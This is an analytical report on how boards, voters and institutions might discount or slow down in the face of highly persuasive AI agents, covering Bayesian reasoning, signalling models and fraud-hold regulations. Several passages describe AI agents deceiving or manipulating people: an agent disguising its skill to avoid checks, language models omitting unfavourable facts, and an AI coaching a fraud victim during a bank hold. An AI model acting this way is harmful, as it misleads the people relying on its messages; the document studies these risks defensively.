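A simple calculation shows why the default can be sensible. If a share *h* of statements is honest, and a listener believes a share *T* of the honest ones and rejects a share *L* of the lies, the listener judges correctly in a share

*hT* + (1 − *h*)*L*

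of cases. Suppose a trusting director believes 80% of honest statements and rejects 40% of lies, while a suspicious one scores 60% on both. If 90% of a supplier's statements are honest, the trusting director is right 76% of the time and the suspicious one 60%. If only 30% are honest, the trusting director is right 52% of the time and the suspicious one still 60%. With these figures, suspicion improves accuracy only when more than half of the statements are lies. It may still be worthwhile below that level, because believing one lie about a factory could cost the board far more than doubting several true statements about delivery times.

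The calculation assumes that suspicious people judge from the message alone. Stel and colleagues also cite research in which people became better at detecting lies by knowing the situation, asking well-chosen questions and using evidence strategically. Postponing a vote just to reread the letter may therefore help a board little.

Refusing quickly may also keep people from learning whom to trust. Stel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who generally trust others were better at spotting lies in simulated job interviews than people who generally distrust them. One explanation is that distrustful people avoid situations where someone might deceive them, so they get less practice. If so, a board that rejects every offer from an AI agent without reading it would be slow to learn which agents are reliable.

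### Campaign texts that nobody answers

People can easily ignore a persuader in daily life, but they rarely do so in experiments, where they have agreed to take part. Of the 1,025 people in the British experiment who reached a notice before their chat, ten who were shown the chatbot's intent and five who were shown only the AI label left before the chat began. These numbers are too small to show whether the notices differed in effect. Unsolicited messages are better for studying people who do not engage at all.

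Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia candidate who used them, told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI".

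According to Tadepalli, 1.7% of voters replied to one campaign's chatbot, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people the campaign targeted. These figures alone don't show that voters recognised a persuasive machine and refused to talk to it.

But many of them may not have known that an AI was involved. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. A voter who ignores the first text has not refused to talk to an AI unless that text mentions one. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in their first message, so silence there could be a reaction to AI, but only if the voter read the message.

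Ordinary campaign texts have the same problem. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reports that many voters feel overwhelmed and annoyed by political texts and have started to ignore them. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that texting worked until campaigns overused it. In marketing material for an AI texting product, Subtext reports a 2% response to a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts. It describes its best result, 4.77%, as nearly five times the industry standard, which would put an ordinary response rate at about 1%. This benchmark is weak evidence because it comes from a seller, but if it is roughly right, 1.7% is not unusually low.

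Reply rates also depend on how each company counts. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller of AI texting, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. These figures could agree if he counts only long exchanges as conversations, or if many voters received several texts each. Without a common definition, we can learn little from comparing one campaign's AI texts with another's human ones.

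Some voters are suspicious. Stefanie Party, a 44-year-old in Ohio who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even if an AI claimed to give her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it. She also found the texts extremely annoying, so both distrust and annoyance would lead her to ignore them. But the founder of an AI texting company told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more inclined to reply, and have longer conversations, when they know they are texting with an AI. His evidence was anecdotal, and he has a product to sell.

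A campaign could settle much of this by sending the same first message to randomly chosen voters, with an AI notice for half of them. It could then compare how many people in each group replied and use phone records to compare how long they took. A low reply rate would not mean that the texts had failed, because a voter can read a text, never reply and still vote. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that political texts in general can slightly raise turnout.

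### Haggling between carmakers and their suppliers

Companies that already depend on each other can rarely ignore each other's messages. The best-known evidence on what distrust costs them comes from a survey of the car industry, done long before AI agents could negotiate. In *The Role of Trustworthiness in Reducing Transaction Costs and Improving Performance*, Dyer and Chu (2003) examined 344 relationships between carmakers and suppliers in the United States, Japan and South Korea. They compared each supplier's trust in the carmaker with the relationship's transaction costs, which are the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements, not the cost of the parts.

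Where suppliers trusted the carmaker more, transaction costs were lower and the companies shared more information. Compared with the most trusted carmaker, the least trusted one had transaction costs about five times as high and spent a much larger share of its face-to-face time with suppliers on contracts and haggling. This evidence is among the most relevant on suspicion between firms because it covers real contracts and the time people spend negotiating them.

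This is a correlation, however, and distrust may not have caused the haggling. A carmaker that demands price cuts every year will have long arguments with its suppliers and also lose their trust. Haggling can also cause distrust. Companies that have worked together for twenty years may trust each other and also have standard contracts that leave little to negotiate. Customs and laws also differ between the three countries. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need something that changed trust without changing prices, contracts or the length of the relationship.

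Mayo and colleagues also cite some laboratory research in which distrust harmed negotiations, and suggest that distrustful people may find meanings that nobody intended. If a supplier's agent proposes a standard clause on late payment, a distrustful buyer might take it as a sign that the supplier is short of cash and spend a week investigating. The negotiation would take longer, but the buyer would believe the extra week was necessary.

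Dyer and Chu's measure is the share of meeting time spent haggling, which is still not the time taken to reach a decision. A smaller share can even mean more hours of haggling, since a pair of companies that haggles for half of a ten-hour total spends five hours on it, while a pair that haggles for a tenth of 100 hours spends ten. Neither the share nor the hours show how many weeks pass between a proposal and a signature. The survey also covers only companies that were already doing business with each other. A supplier that distrusted a carmaker enough to turn down its first offer would not be in the sample, so the survey could detect distrust that led to long negotiations but not distrust that led to quick refusals.

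## Is it rational to discount a very persuasive speaker?

A board that discounts a brilliant letter from a supplier's AI agent may be stubborn, but it is being sensible if the agent could have written an equally brilliant letter for a bad contract. Similarly, two companies that haggle over every clause may be wasting time, or they may have learned that the other side's assurances are unreliable.

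### When a convincing case stops being evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the letter should count. Let *p* be the probability that the contract is good before the board reads anything. Let *a* be the chance that the advocate makes a convincing case if the contract is good, and *b* the chance of an equally convincing case if it is bad. After a convincing case, the probability that the contract is good becomes

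*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose half of the contracts that reach the board are good, and a human sales manager makes a convincing case for 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 200 contracts, 80 good ones and 30 bad ones come with a convincing case, so such a case raises the probability that a contract is good from 0.50 to 80/110, or about 0.73. Now suppose a superhuman agent makes a convincing case for 98% of the good contracts and 95% of the bad ones. The probability rises only to 98/193, or about 0.51, so the board learns almost nothing from the agent's cases, even though they are much better written.

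Eloquence alone is not a reason to discount a speaker. An agent that convinced the board of 98% of good contracts and still only 30% of bad ones would raise the probability that a contract is good to 0.77, slightly more than the sales manager would. A convincing case loses its value as evidence when the speaker can make one for bad contracts too.

The board can still look for evidence that the agent did not write. Suppose it sends an engineer to the factory and phones some customers, and that 90% of good contracts and 10% of bad ones pass this check, whatever the letter said. A contract that passes then has a probability of about 0.90 of being good. The letter adds almost nothing to that figure, since a passed check would also give 0.90 without it.

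To see how this affects decision time, suppose a good contract gains the company £1 million and a bad one loses it £1 million. The last column shows how much the check improves the expected result once the board has read a convincing letter.

| Advocate | Belief after a convincing letter | Belief after the letter and a passed check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80% and 30%) | 0.73 | 0.96 | £173,000 |
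| Superhuman (98% and 95%) | 0.51 | 0.90 | £392,000 |

If the check takes two weeks and costs £200,000 in staff time and lost discounts, the board should sign at once if the letter comes from the sales manager, but check first if it comes from the superhuman agent. Defensive slowing is then the rational response to a more skilled persuader. But a rational board may also refuse quickly. If a bad contract lost £1.5 million, the agent's letter would not justify signing, and the check would be worth about £383,000. If the check cost more than that, the board should refuse at once.

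This reasoning requires the board to know how skilled the agent is. If the directors think it equally likely to be ordinary or superhuman, a convincing letter should raise their belief to about 0.59. If they mistake a superhuman agent for an ordinary one, their belief will rise to 0.73 and they may sign without checking. A capable agent therefore has a reason to write like a merely competent salesperson.

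### Refusing to be argued into things

Alexander (2019), in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay later reposted on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes reaching a similar conclusion by reading pseudohistory. A book by Immanuel Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who all had apparently overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted each other. Some of these convincing arguments had to be wrong, so Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

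Alexander calls this attitude *epistemic learned helplessness*, which means not trying to evaluate arguments because one's evaluations have proved worthless. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then *a* equals *b* in the formula and the probability doesn't change. Alexander therefore calls ignoring the argument "the correct Bayesian action".

A board could test itself the way the fringe authors tested Alexander. It could ask a comparable AI to write a letter arguing that the same contract is a mistake. If that letter is just as convincing, the directors will know that they can't rely on feeling convinced.

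Alexander applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, and trusts ordinary reasoning elsewhere. This restriction matters because *b* depends on the reader as well as the writer. An agent that can sell 95% of bad contracts to the directors might sell only 40% of them to a purchasing engineer with twenty years' experience of machine parts. If the engineer finds the letter convincing, the probability rises to about 0.71. Passing her the letter may take a day, much less time than a factory visit.

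Discounting persuasive speakers can make decisions faster or slower. A person who never accepts beliefs that sound weird can refuse immediately. The medical profession, Alexander's example, is much slower because it waits for repeated studies and reviews before it trusts a plausible new finding.

Trusting persuasive arguments and discounting them can both lead to mistakes. Alexander thinks that people who trust them are more likely to fall for homeopathy or be drawn into terrorism, but also that only these people can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A board that ignores every clever letter will sometimes miss an unusual offer that really is better.

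### What unverifiable messages can convey

Alexander's problem concerns a reader who cannot judge arguments. Economists have found that even a perfectly rational reader should discount a speaker whose interests differ from the reader's. They call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the sender is free to say anything.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows a number that matters to both sides, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible numbers into ranges and reports only which range contains the true one. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike, provided they settle on the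 equilibrium with the most ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem is correct.

In one example, a factory can deliver anywhere from 0 to 100,000 parts a year, with every figure equally likely. The board wants to order exactly what the factory can deliver, while the supplier wants an order 10,000 larger, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the order and what it wants. The board can't believe an exact figure, because the supplier would exaggerate it. The most the supplier can credibly convey is whether capacity is below or above 30,000. The board then orders 15,000 if it is below and 65,000 if it is above. A supplier with a capacity of exactly 30,000 would like an order of 40,000, which is equally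 far from both orders, so it gains nothing by lying.

If the supplier wanted only 2,000 extra parts, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, but if it wanted 25,000 or more, it could convey nothing.

In this calculation, the conflict of interest limits how much an agent can tell a rational board, so a superhumanly eloquent agent could tell it no more than a dull one could. The board would also have no reason to spend longer on the better-written letter, unless that letter contained something the board could check.

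### Assuming the worst about what is missing

Many claims in a contract can be checked, and that changes the result. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Milgrom proves that the salesman then reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman can only lose by withholding it.

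Suppose four suppliers delivered 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% of their orders on time, and the best one publishes its figure. Buyers now know that a silent supplier has at most 90%, so the supplier with 90% publishes too, followed by the one with 80%. Buyers can then infer the last supplier's figure from its silence. Being suspicious of silence requires no investigation by the buyer and might even save time, because a supplier who expects this suspicion will send the full record with the offer.

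The result depends on the buyer knowing that something is missing, which is hard when the other side has far more data than the buyer can read. Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium of that version, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An agent might show the board ten of the supplier's customer ratings, the lowest of them 92 out of 100. At most two customers can have given lower ratings if the supplier has only 12, but 390 may have done so if it has 400. A rational board should therefore be less impressed by the same ten ratings when the agent had more to choose from.

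*Verification Required* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a persuasion game between language models. When senders had to make verifiable disclosures, they largely stopped fabricating facts but started leaving out unfavourable ones. As the information became less credible, receivers became more paranoid and pessimistic. One model left out so much as a sender that receivers grew more sceptical and it persuaded them less. The most persuasive models also tended to be poor at judging other models' messages, so a good sales agent may not make a good buyer.

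Another remedy is to hear from somebody who wants the opposite. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming those facts are verifiable. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. Competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who lacks that knowledge or sophistication, but it can reduce or even remove the need for them if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other cases, only competition combined with sophisticated scepticism works.

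A rival supplier's agent would tell the board about late deliveries, but not that the part will soon be obsolete, because both suppliers want to sell it. Only a director who thought to ask about obsolescence would notice that neither letter included it.

### How fear of bad offers drives out good ones

The previous models take the supplier's offer as given. But if buyers can't tell good offers from bad ones, the good ones may disappear. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars, where owners know the quality of their cars and buyers don't.

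In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *P* of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *P* or less will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is *P*/2. An average car is then worth only 0.75*P* to a buyer, who won't pay *P* for it. The same happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

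A superhuman sales agent could create this problem in markets where buyers used to rely on the quality of an argument. If such agents make every contract look good, suppliers with bad contracts have the most to gain from hiring them. The share of good contracts behind these letters might then fall from 50% to 30%. After a convincing letter, the board would be only about 31% sure that the contract was good, and a passed check would raise that to only 80%. A board that wanted to be 90% sure would have to run a second independent check, which would take more time.

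This pessimistic outcome depends on suppliers having no other way to show quality. Akerlof lists several, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk, and a brand lets disappointed customers punish the seller by not buying again. If a supplier agrees to compensate the board for every late delivery and has the money to do so, the board has less to check before signing and can decide sooner.

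### How a rational judge can still be moved

A rational listener can still be persuaded. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

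The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out, such as which tests to order and whom to question, and must report the full result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant then has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

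The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. Still, only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. The judge decides 70 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can always gain if there is some information he would want to share and the listener clearly prefers one option before hearing any of it, and that no other form of communication would give him more. In a yes-or-no decision, this limits how often persuasion can succeed. If the board initially puts the probability that a contract is good at *p*, and signs only when that probability reaches *t*, a persuader can get it to sign at most *p*/*t* of the time. Suppose a bad contract would lose four times what a good one gains, so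 that *t* is 0.8. With *p* at 0.5, a rational board signs at most 62.5% of the time, however persuasive the agent is.

This reply is therefore compatible with the Bayesian discount. The judge discounts the evidence heavily, so an incriminating result raises her belief only from 0.3 to 0.5, but that is just enough to change her decision.

The result holds when the listener knows how the persuader gathered the evidence and the persuader can't falsify it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention drug trials, whose designs must be registered in advance, and free trial versions of software. The prosecutor may even conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he shows her. A supplier could meet these conditions by commissioning an outside laboratory to test its parts under a published plan. Doing this before approaching the board would shorten the decision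 latency, which is measured from the request. An agent that privately runs fifty analyses and shows the board only one does not meet these conditions, and the board should treat it like Milgrom's secretive salesman.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Tadepalli suggests using this model to think about persuasive AI. A commenter on the post objects that defining all the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. The judge has only two states to consider, but a board choosing a supplier for three years can't list everything that might go wrong. A clever agent could also influence which possibilities the board thinks of.

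### Deals that survive a check

Binder offers a different reply to the fear of skilled persuaders, comparing them to market makers, the financial firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares and earn the difference between the two prices. A persuader can learn what many people want, find exchanges that benefit all of them, and keep part of the gain. Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson as Democratic leader in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap seats they valued less for ones they valued more. Many senators accepted these trades even though they disliked and distrusted him.

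The senators could accept Johnson's deals without trusting his character, because each senator knew which committee he wanted and could see whether he got it. That check took almost no time and was nearly perfect. An AI with superhuman skill at finding deals this easy to check could shorten decisions even among suspicious people.

Binder's argument also affects the starting probability that a proposal is good. If an agent searches until it finds contracts that benefit both sides, perhaps 90% of its proposals are good instead of 50%. A convincing letter still adds almost nothing, but the board is already about 90% confident, as it was after a passed check in the original example. The board would need evidence for the 90% figure, such as a long record of good proposals from the same agent. It might check the first ten contracts slowly and then approve the eleventh in an afternoon.

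The reply is much weaker when the benefits are hard to verify. For example, a supplier's promise to put the board's orders first in a shortage may not be tested for two years. Binder acknowledges that some offers are hard to evaluate, and mentions the hope that a "guardian-angel AI" on the buyer's side could compare them and negotiate. Such an assistant might finish in minutes the work that takes lawyers two weeks.

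But the fast check would have to be independent, because it is of limited use if the same persuader can win it over. Suppose the supplier's agent talks the assistant into approving the contract half the time, and the other half the assistant works as well as the original check. An approval then raises the board's belief to 0.64 instead of 0.90.

Even a deal that passes every check may leave a problem. Binder argues that each person could benefit from trading with a powerful AI even though everyone would prefer that it did not become so powerful. Anyone who refuses to trade gives up the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop the others. The Bayesian discount can't solve this problem, because the board would have no good reason to doubt the contract. Some organisations restrict lobbying by their own members instead of judging each request on its merits.

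### Do people reason like this?

Researchers can tell a language model to reason this way. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), they told the listening model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and to remember that the sender wanted to influence it. People don't get such instructions, and an experiment that compared them with a rational listener found large differences.

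In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders tried to get people to choose a particular option in a game. The researchers calculated what a purely rational listener would have chosen from the information in each conversation. In one version of the game, OpenAI's model o3 persuaded 51% of people, but the same conversations would have persuaded only 2% of rational listeners. In another version, the figures were 66% and 17%.

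People were much easier to persuade than the theory assumes, but this did not make their choices worse. They chose the same option as the rational listener 61% of the time. In another 20% of cases, the two options looked equally good on the information revealed. In the remaining 19%, the person's option was better when judged with full information, perhaps because people knew or guessed something that the calculation left out. Being easily persuaded may be more harmful when the persuader profits from a bad choice.

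The warning experiments with chatbots give the theory some support. People who learned of a chatbot's motives moved about half as far towards its position as people who did not, and Bayes' rule also predicts that they would move less. It is unclear whether half is the right amount, because the researchers did not measure how often the same chatbot could have persuaded people of the opposite position.

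Greubel and colleagues' experiment on index funds comes closer to measuring that. Their chatbot was about as persuasive when it promoted the worse provider as when it promoted the better one. For an investor who couldn't judge its reasoning, the recommendation was almost no evidence of which provider was better, much like a letter from the superhuman agent. Yet investors who were told of the bank's financial interest followed the recommendation about as much as those who weren't. They could have checked it by calculating both sets of fees, but that would have taken time.

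## What do institutions do when they suspect manipulation?

An investor who calculates both sets of fees before following a chatbot's advice is choosing to be careful. Institutions often prefer not to rely on that choice, so they adopt rules in advance that require a pause or forbid the conversation altogether. These rules are useful evidence on defensive slowing because many state the delay in days. They were mostly written with human fraudsters, salespeople and lobbyists in mind, but several would apply unchanged if an AI did the persuading.

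### Why an organisation closes its door

Economists use the term *influence activities* for the effort people put into swaying a decision-maker. In the usual example, the division heads of a large company know things that the chief executive needs to know, but they also want bigger budgets. They polish presentations, collect outside job offers to prove their worth and find reasons to stop by her office. Some of this informs her, but it also takes time from their other work and may push her towards a worse decision. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) treats the lost time and worse decisions as part of the explanation for how companies organise themselves.

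A company can reduce wasteful lobbying by giving the chief executive less discretion or by making her harder to reach. Because it then loses some information, this is worthwhile mainly for decisions that matter a great deal to the people competing over them and little to the company as a whole. Suppose 12 department heads each spend five hours a week lobbying for a larger share of a fixed travel budget, and an hour of their time costs £60. The lobbying costs £3,600 a week. If the finance director learns enough from it to improve the split by £1,000 a week, the company gains £2,600 a week by dividing the budget by headcount and refusing to discuss it.

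Similarly, a manufacturer choosing between two equally good suppliers hardly cares which one wins, though the contract is worth a lot to each of them. It therefore loses little by taking sealed bids and picking the cheaper one. But if the suppliers differ in ways that only they know about, refusing to talk to them could be expensive.

With persuasive AI, lobbying mainly uses up the time of the person being lobbied. A department head can lobby only as much as her working day allows, but an AI agent can write the finance director a tailored memo every morning for almost nothing. AI also makes effort weaker evidence of belief, since a manager who gave up three evenings for a proposal probably believed in it. Both changes should make closed channels more attractive, although this applies the theory well beyond the companies it was meant to describe.

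An organisation that fears manipulation may stop listening to persuaders, but this doesn't necessarily slow its decisions. Dividing a budget by headcount takes a minute, and opening sealed bids may take an afternoon. The organisation can therefore decide faster, though with less information.

### Holding suspicious payments

Banks face a harder problem, because a customer deceived by a fraudster is usually the one insisting on the payment. Since 30 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have been able to hold such a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The ordinary limit is the end of the next business day, and most transfers arrive within seconds. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), published by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, explains when they may hold a payment.

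To delay a payment, the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA places this threshold between speculation and knowledge. The suspicion must rest on some objective fact, and an unusual payment is only a reason to look further. The bank must find these grounds by the end of the next business day to use the extra time. It may hold the payment only to contact the payer, the police or the other firms involved and work out whether to pay. Once it establishes that it should pay, it must do so at once, even if days remain.

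The bank must normally tell the payer why it is suspicious. It must also cover any interest or late-payment charges that the delay causes, but not the profit from an investment the payer missed.

Besides gathering facts, firms that responded to the FCA's consultation wanted to use the extra time to try to talk the payer out of the payment, and they asked the FCA to confirm that this was allowed. The FCA replied that nothing in the regulation prevents it. Refusing the payment may not be enough, because by this stage the payer may trust the fraudster and can send the money through another bank. The minister responsible at the time, quoted in EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, hoped that banks and police would reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell".

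The hold is therefore partly a chance for the bank to change the payer's mind. Its value depends on whether the bank can make its case without constant interruption from the fraudster. A human fraudster may be busy with other victims, but an AI could stay in touch with the payer throughout the four days and prepare her for the bank's questions.

American brokerage firms can wait much longer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, allows them to hold a withdrawal or a securities trade under its rule *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The firm must reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Exploitation includes taking control of a person's money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence", which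 covers more than lies about identity. For example, a nephew might wear his aunt down over several months until she signs over her savings, without ever telling her anything false.

The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm must immediately start an internal review. If the review supports its suspicion, the firm can extend the hold by 10 business days, and by another 30 if it has also notified a state authority or a court. The hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, and authorities can extend it further. Within two business days, the firm must also tell everyone authorised to trade on the account and any "trusted contact" the customer has named, but it can leave out people it suspects.

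Only staff in a supervisory, compliance or legal role may authorise the hold. This probably helps protect the decision from persuasion, because those staff are less likely than the customer's own broker to have spent weeks on the phone with the customer or the nephew. Firms don't have to use the rule, which mainly protects those that do from liability under other FINRA rules.

FINRA now wants firms to have a similar power for customers of every age. In January 2026, its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) asked for comments on a new Rule 2166, which would allow a delay of five business days when fraud is suspected. Fraudsters use "urgency and isolation" against people of all ages, and a pause gives the firm a chance to reach the customer, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Proposes Changes to Combat Fraud and Protect Senior Investors*. FINRA had raised the delay to ten business days by the time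 it filed the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 13 August, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, a police officer can order banks to restrict a person's transactions for up to 30 days if the officer reasonably believes that person is about to send money to a scammer. The police can extend the order up to five times. The government presented this power as a last resort for people who still believe a scammer after relatives and officers have tried to convince them otherwise. People under an order can still ask for money to live on.

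| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | The bank | 4 business days |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer | A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer at the firm | 55 business days, unless an authority extends it |
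| FINRA Rule 2166 (proposed) | Reasonable belief that fraud is under way | The firm | 10 business days |
| Singapore's Protection from Scams Act | Reasonable belief that a person will pay a scammer | The police | 180 days |

These four cases are clear examples of delay used to counter suspected manipulation, but in each one an institution slows down somebody else's decision. A company board that puts off a vote because it distrusts a supplier is delaying its own decision, so it bears the consequences itself and can end the delay whenever it likes.

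### Do the holds work?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where states adopted similar laws at different times. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) uses those differences in timing to compare places with and without the laws. After adoption, financial professionals reported fewer cases of elder abuse to the Treasury, and financial crimes against older people also fell in FBI data. The FBI data make it more convincing that abuse fell, since firms might have sent the Treasury fewer reports because they were handling more cases themselves.

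In another draft, Carlin and colleagues put the fall at 0.3 cases a month per county by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth, a modest 7% and 15% of a standard deviation. The laws also allowed firms to call a customer's trusted contacts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from the calls. The effect was larger where older people were more isolated, which suggests that hearing from someone other than the fraudster mattered.

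Britain began requiring banks to reimburse many scam victims three weeks before it gave banks the power to delay payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses from scams on Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. It attributes the fall mainly to the reimbursement rule. Fraud fell most at the firms where rates had been highest, which also had the most to lose under the rule. The delays may have helped, but banks were probably more willing to use them because they would otherwise have had to reimburse victims.

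Some of the fraud also seems to have moved, since a persuader who is slowed in one channel can look for a faster one. Frontier Economics reports that losses from scam payments to international accounts, which the reimbursement rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year after 2023.

Banks are moderately positive about state hold laws. In the ABA Foundation's *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*, a survey from the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association, 18 of the 42 banks that had used their state's law to hold or refuse a transaction said it had been useful in preventing exploitation, and 14 thought it was too early to judge. Just over half wanted longer holds than the law allowed. One bank in New Hampshire said a hold had saved a customer from losing $30,000. These opinions come from firms that lobby for such laws, so they are weak evidence of how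 much fraud the laws prevent. FINRA also relied on feedback from interested parties when it judged its own protections for older customers helpful and effective in 2020.

More states are adopting transaction-hold laws. About half had one for banks by January 2025. The Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's guidance, *Financial Institution Transaction Hold Authority*, covers a law that took effect on 1 July 2026.

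The FCA expects British banks to record the grounds for each hold, how long it lasted and whether the payment finally went through. If those records were published in full, they would show how long banks actually wait when they are suspicious, whereas the rules give only the maximum delays. The American survey gives only a rough idea of actual waits. About a fifth of the banks that used holds said theirs lasted five days on average, and others said it depended on the case.

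### Time to change one's mind

A cooling-off period lets a buyer agree at once and withdraw later. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which Britain also put into its own law, normally gives consumers who buy at the door, by phone or online 14 days to cancel without giving a reason. If the trader doesn't mention this right, the buyer gets up to 12 more months. The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales.

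The type of sale triggers the right, even if nobody suspects the particular seller. Legislators have in effect decided that sales of this type are risky enough to give every buyer a second chance. Their suspicion is of the sales method, so an honest seller has to wait as long as a dishonest one. If decision latency ends only when the buyer's answer is binding, the directive can add two weeks to it even for a buyer who never has second thoughts, although the seller may still deliver the next morning.

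How much this protects buyers from persuasive AI depends on how quickly persuasion wears off, which the Oxford experiments did not measure in the first weeks. Many buyers would reconsider in time if most of the fading happens within 14 days, but few would if it takes two months.

The seller can also keep talking to the buyer during a cooling-off period. A bank that holds a payment has a chance to argue against it, but a buyer who is cooling off may hear only from the company that made the sale. An AI agent could check in on the third day, answer a worry on the eighth and suggest an accessory on the twelfth, and by then the buyer would feel rude cancelling.

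The manufacturer's board would have no such right, because these rules protect consumers. It would have to negotiate one, such as a clause letting it leave the three-year contract within the first month. The directors might then be willing to sign by Friday and do their checking afterwards.

### Keeping persuaders out of the room

Some officials are not allowed to hear from a persuader in private. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, bars judges from considering private communications about a pending case, with a few exceptions. A judge who receives one by accident must promptly tell the parties what it contained and let them respond. The federal Administrative Procedure Act has a similar ban for formal agency hearings and requires officials to put any prohibited message on the public record.

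Procurement rules can be even stricter. In Florida, companies bidding for a state contract and their representatives may contact state officials about it only by writing to the procurement officer. This restriction lasts from the call for bids until 72 hours after the agency announces its intended choice, and a company that breaks it can lose the contract.

Each of these rules applies to everybody, so a slow tender doesn't show that officials suspected anyone. The rules also set no waiting period for the decision itself, apart from Florida's 72 hours at the end. They may even save time, because one officer can get through written questions faster than ten officials can meet with bidders. The delay comes when somebody breaks the rule and the judge has to stop, disclose the message and wait for the other side's reply.

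Contact limits send a message to people with a reason to attack it, or stop it from arriving, whereas payment holds give people more time to see through it. Contact limits therefore help against a persuader whose errors the official could not find in any amount of time. An agency could also limit the length of bids. In the Oxford experiments, the AI lost its lead over human debaters when it had to write shorter messages more slowly.

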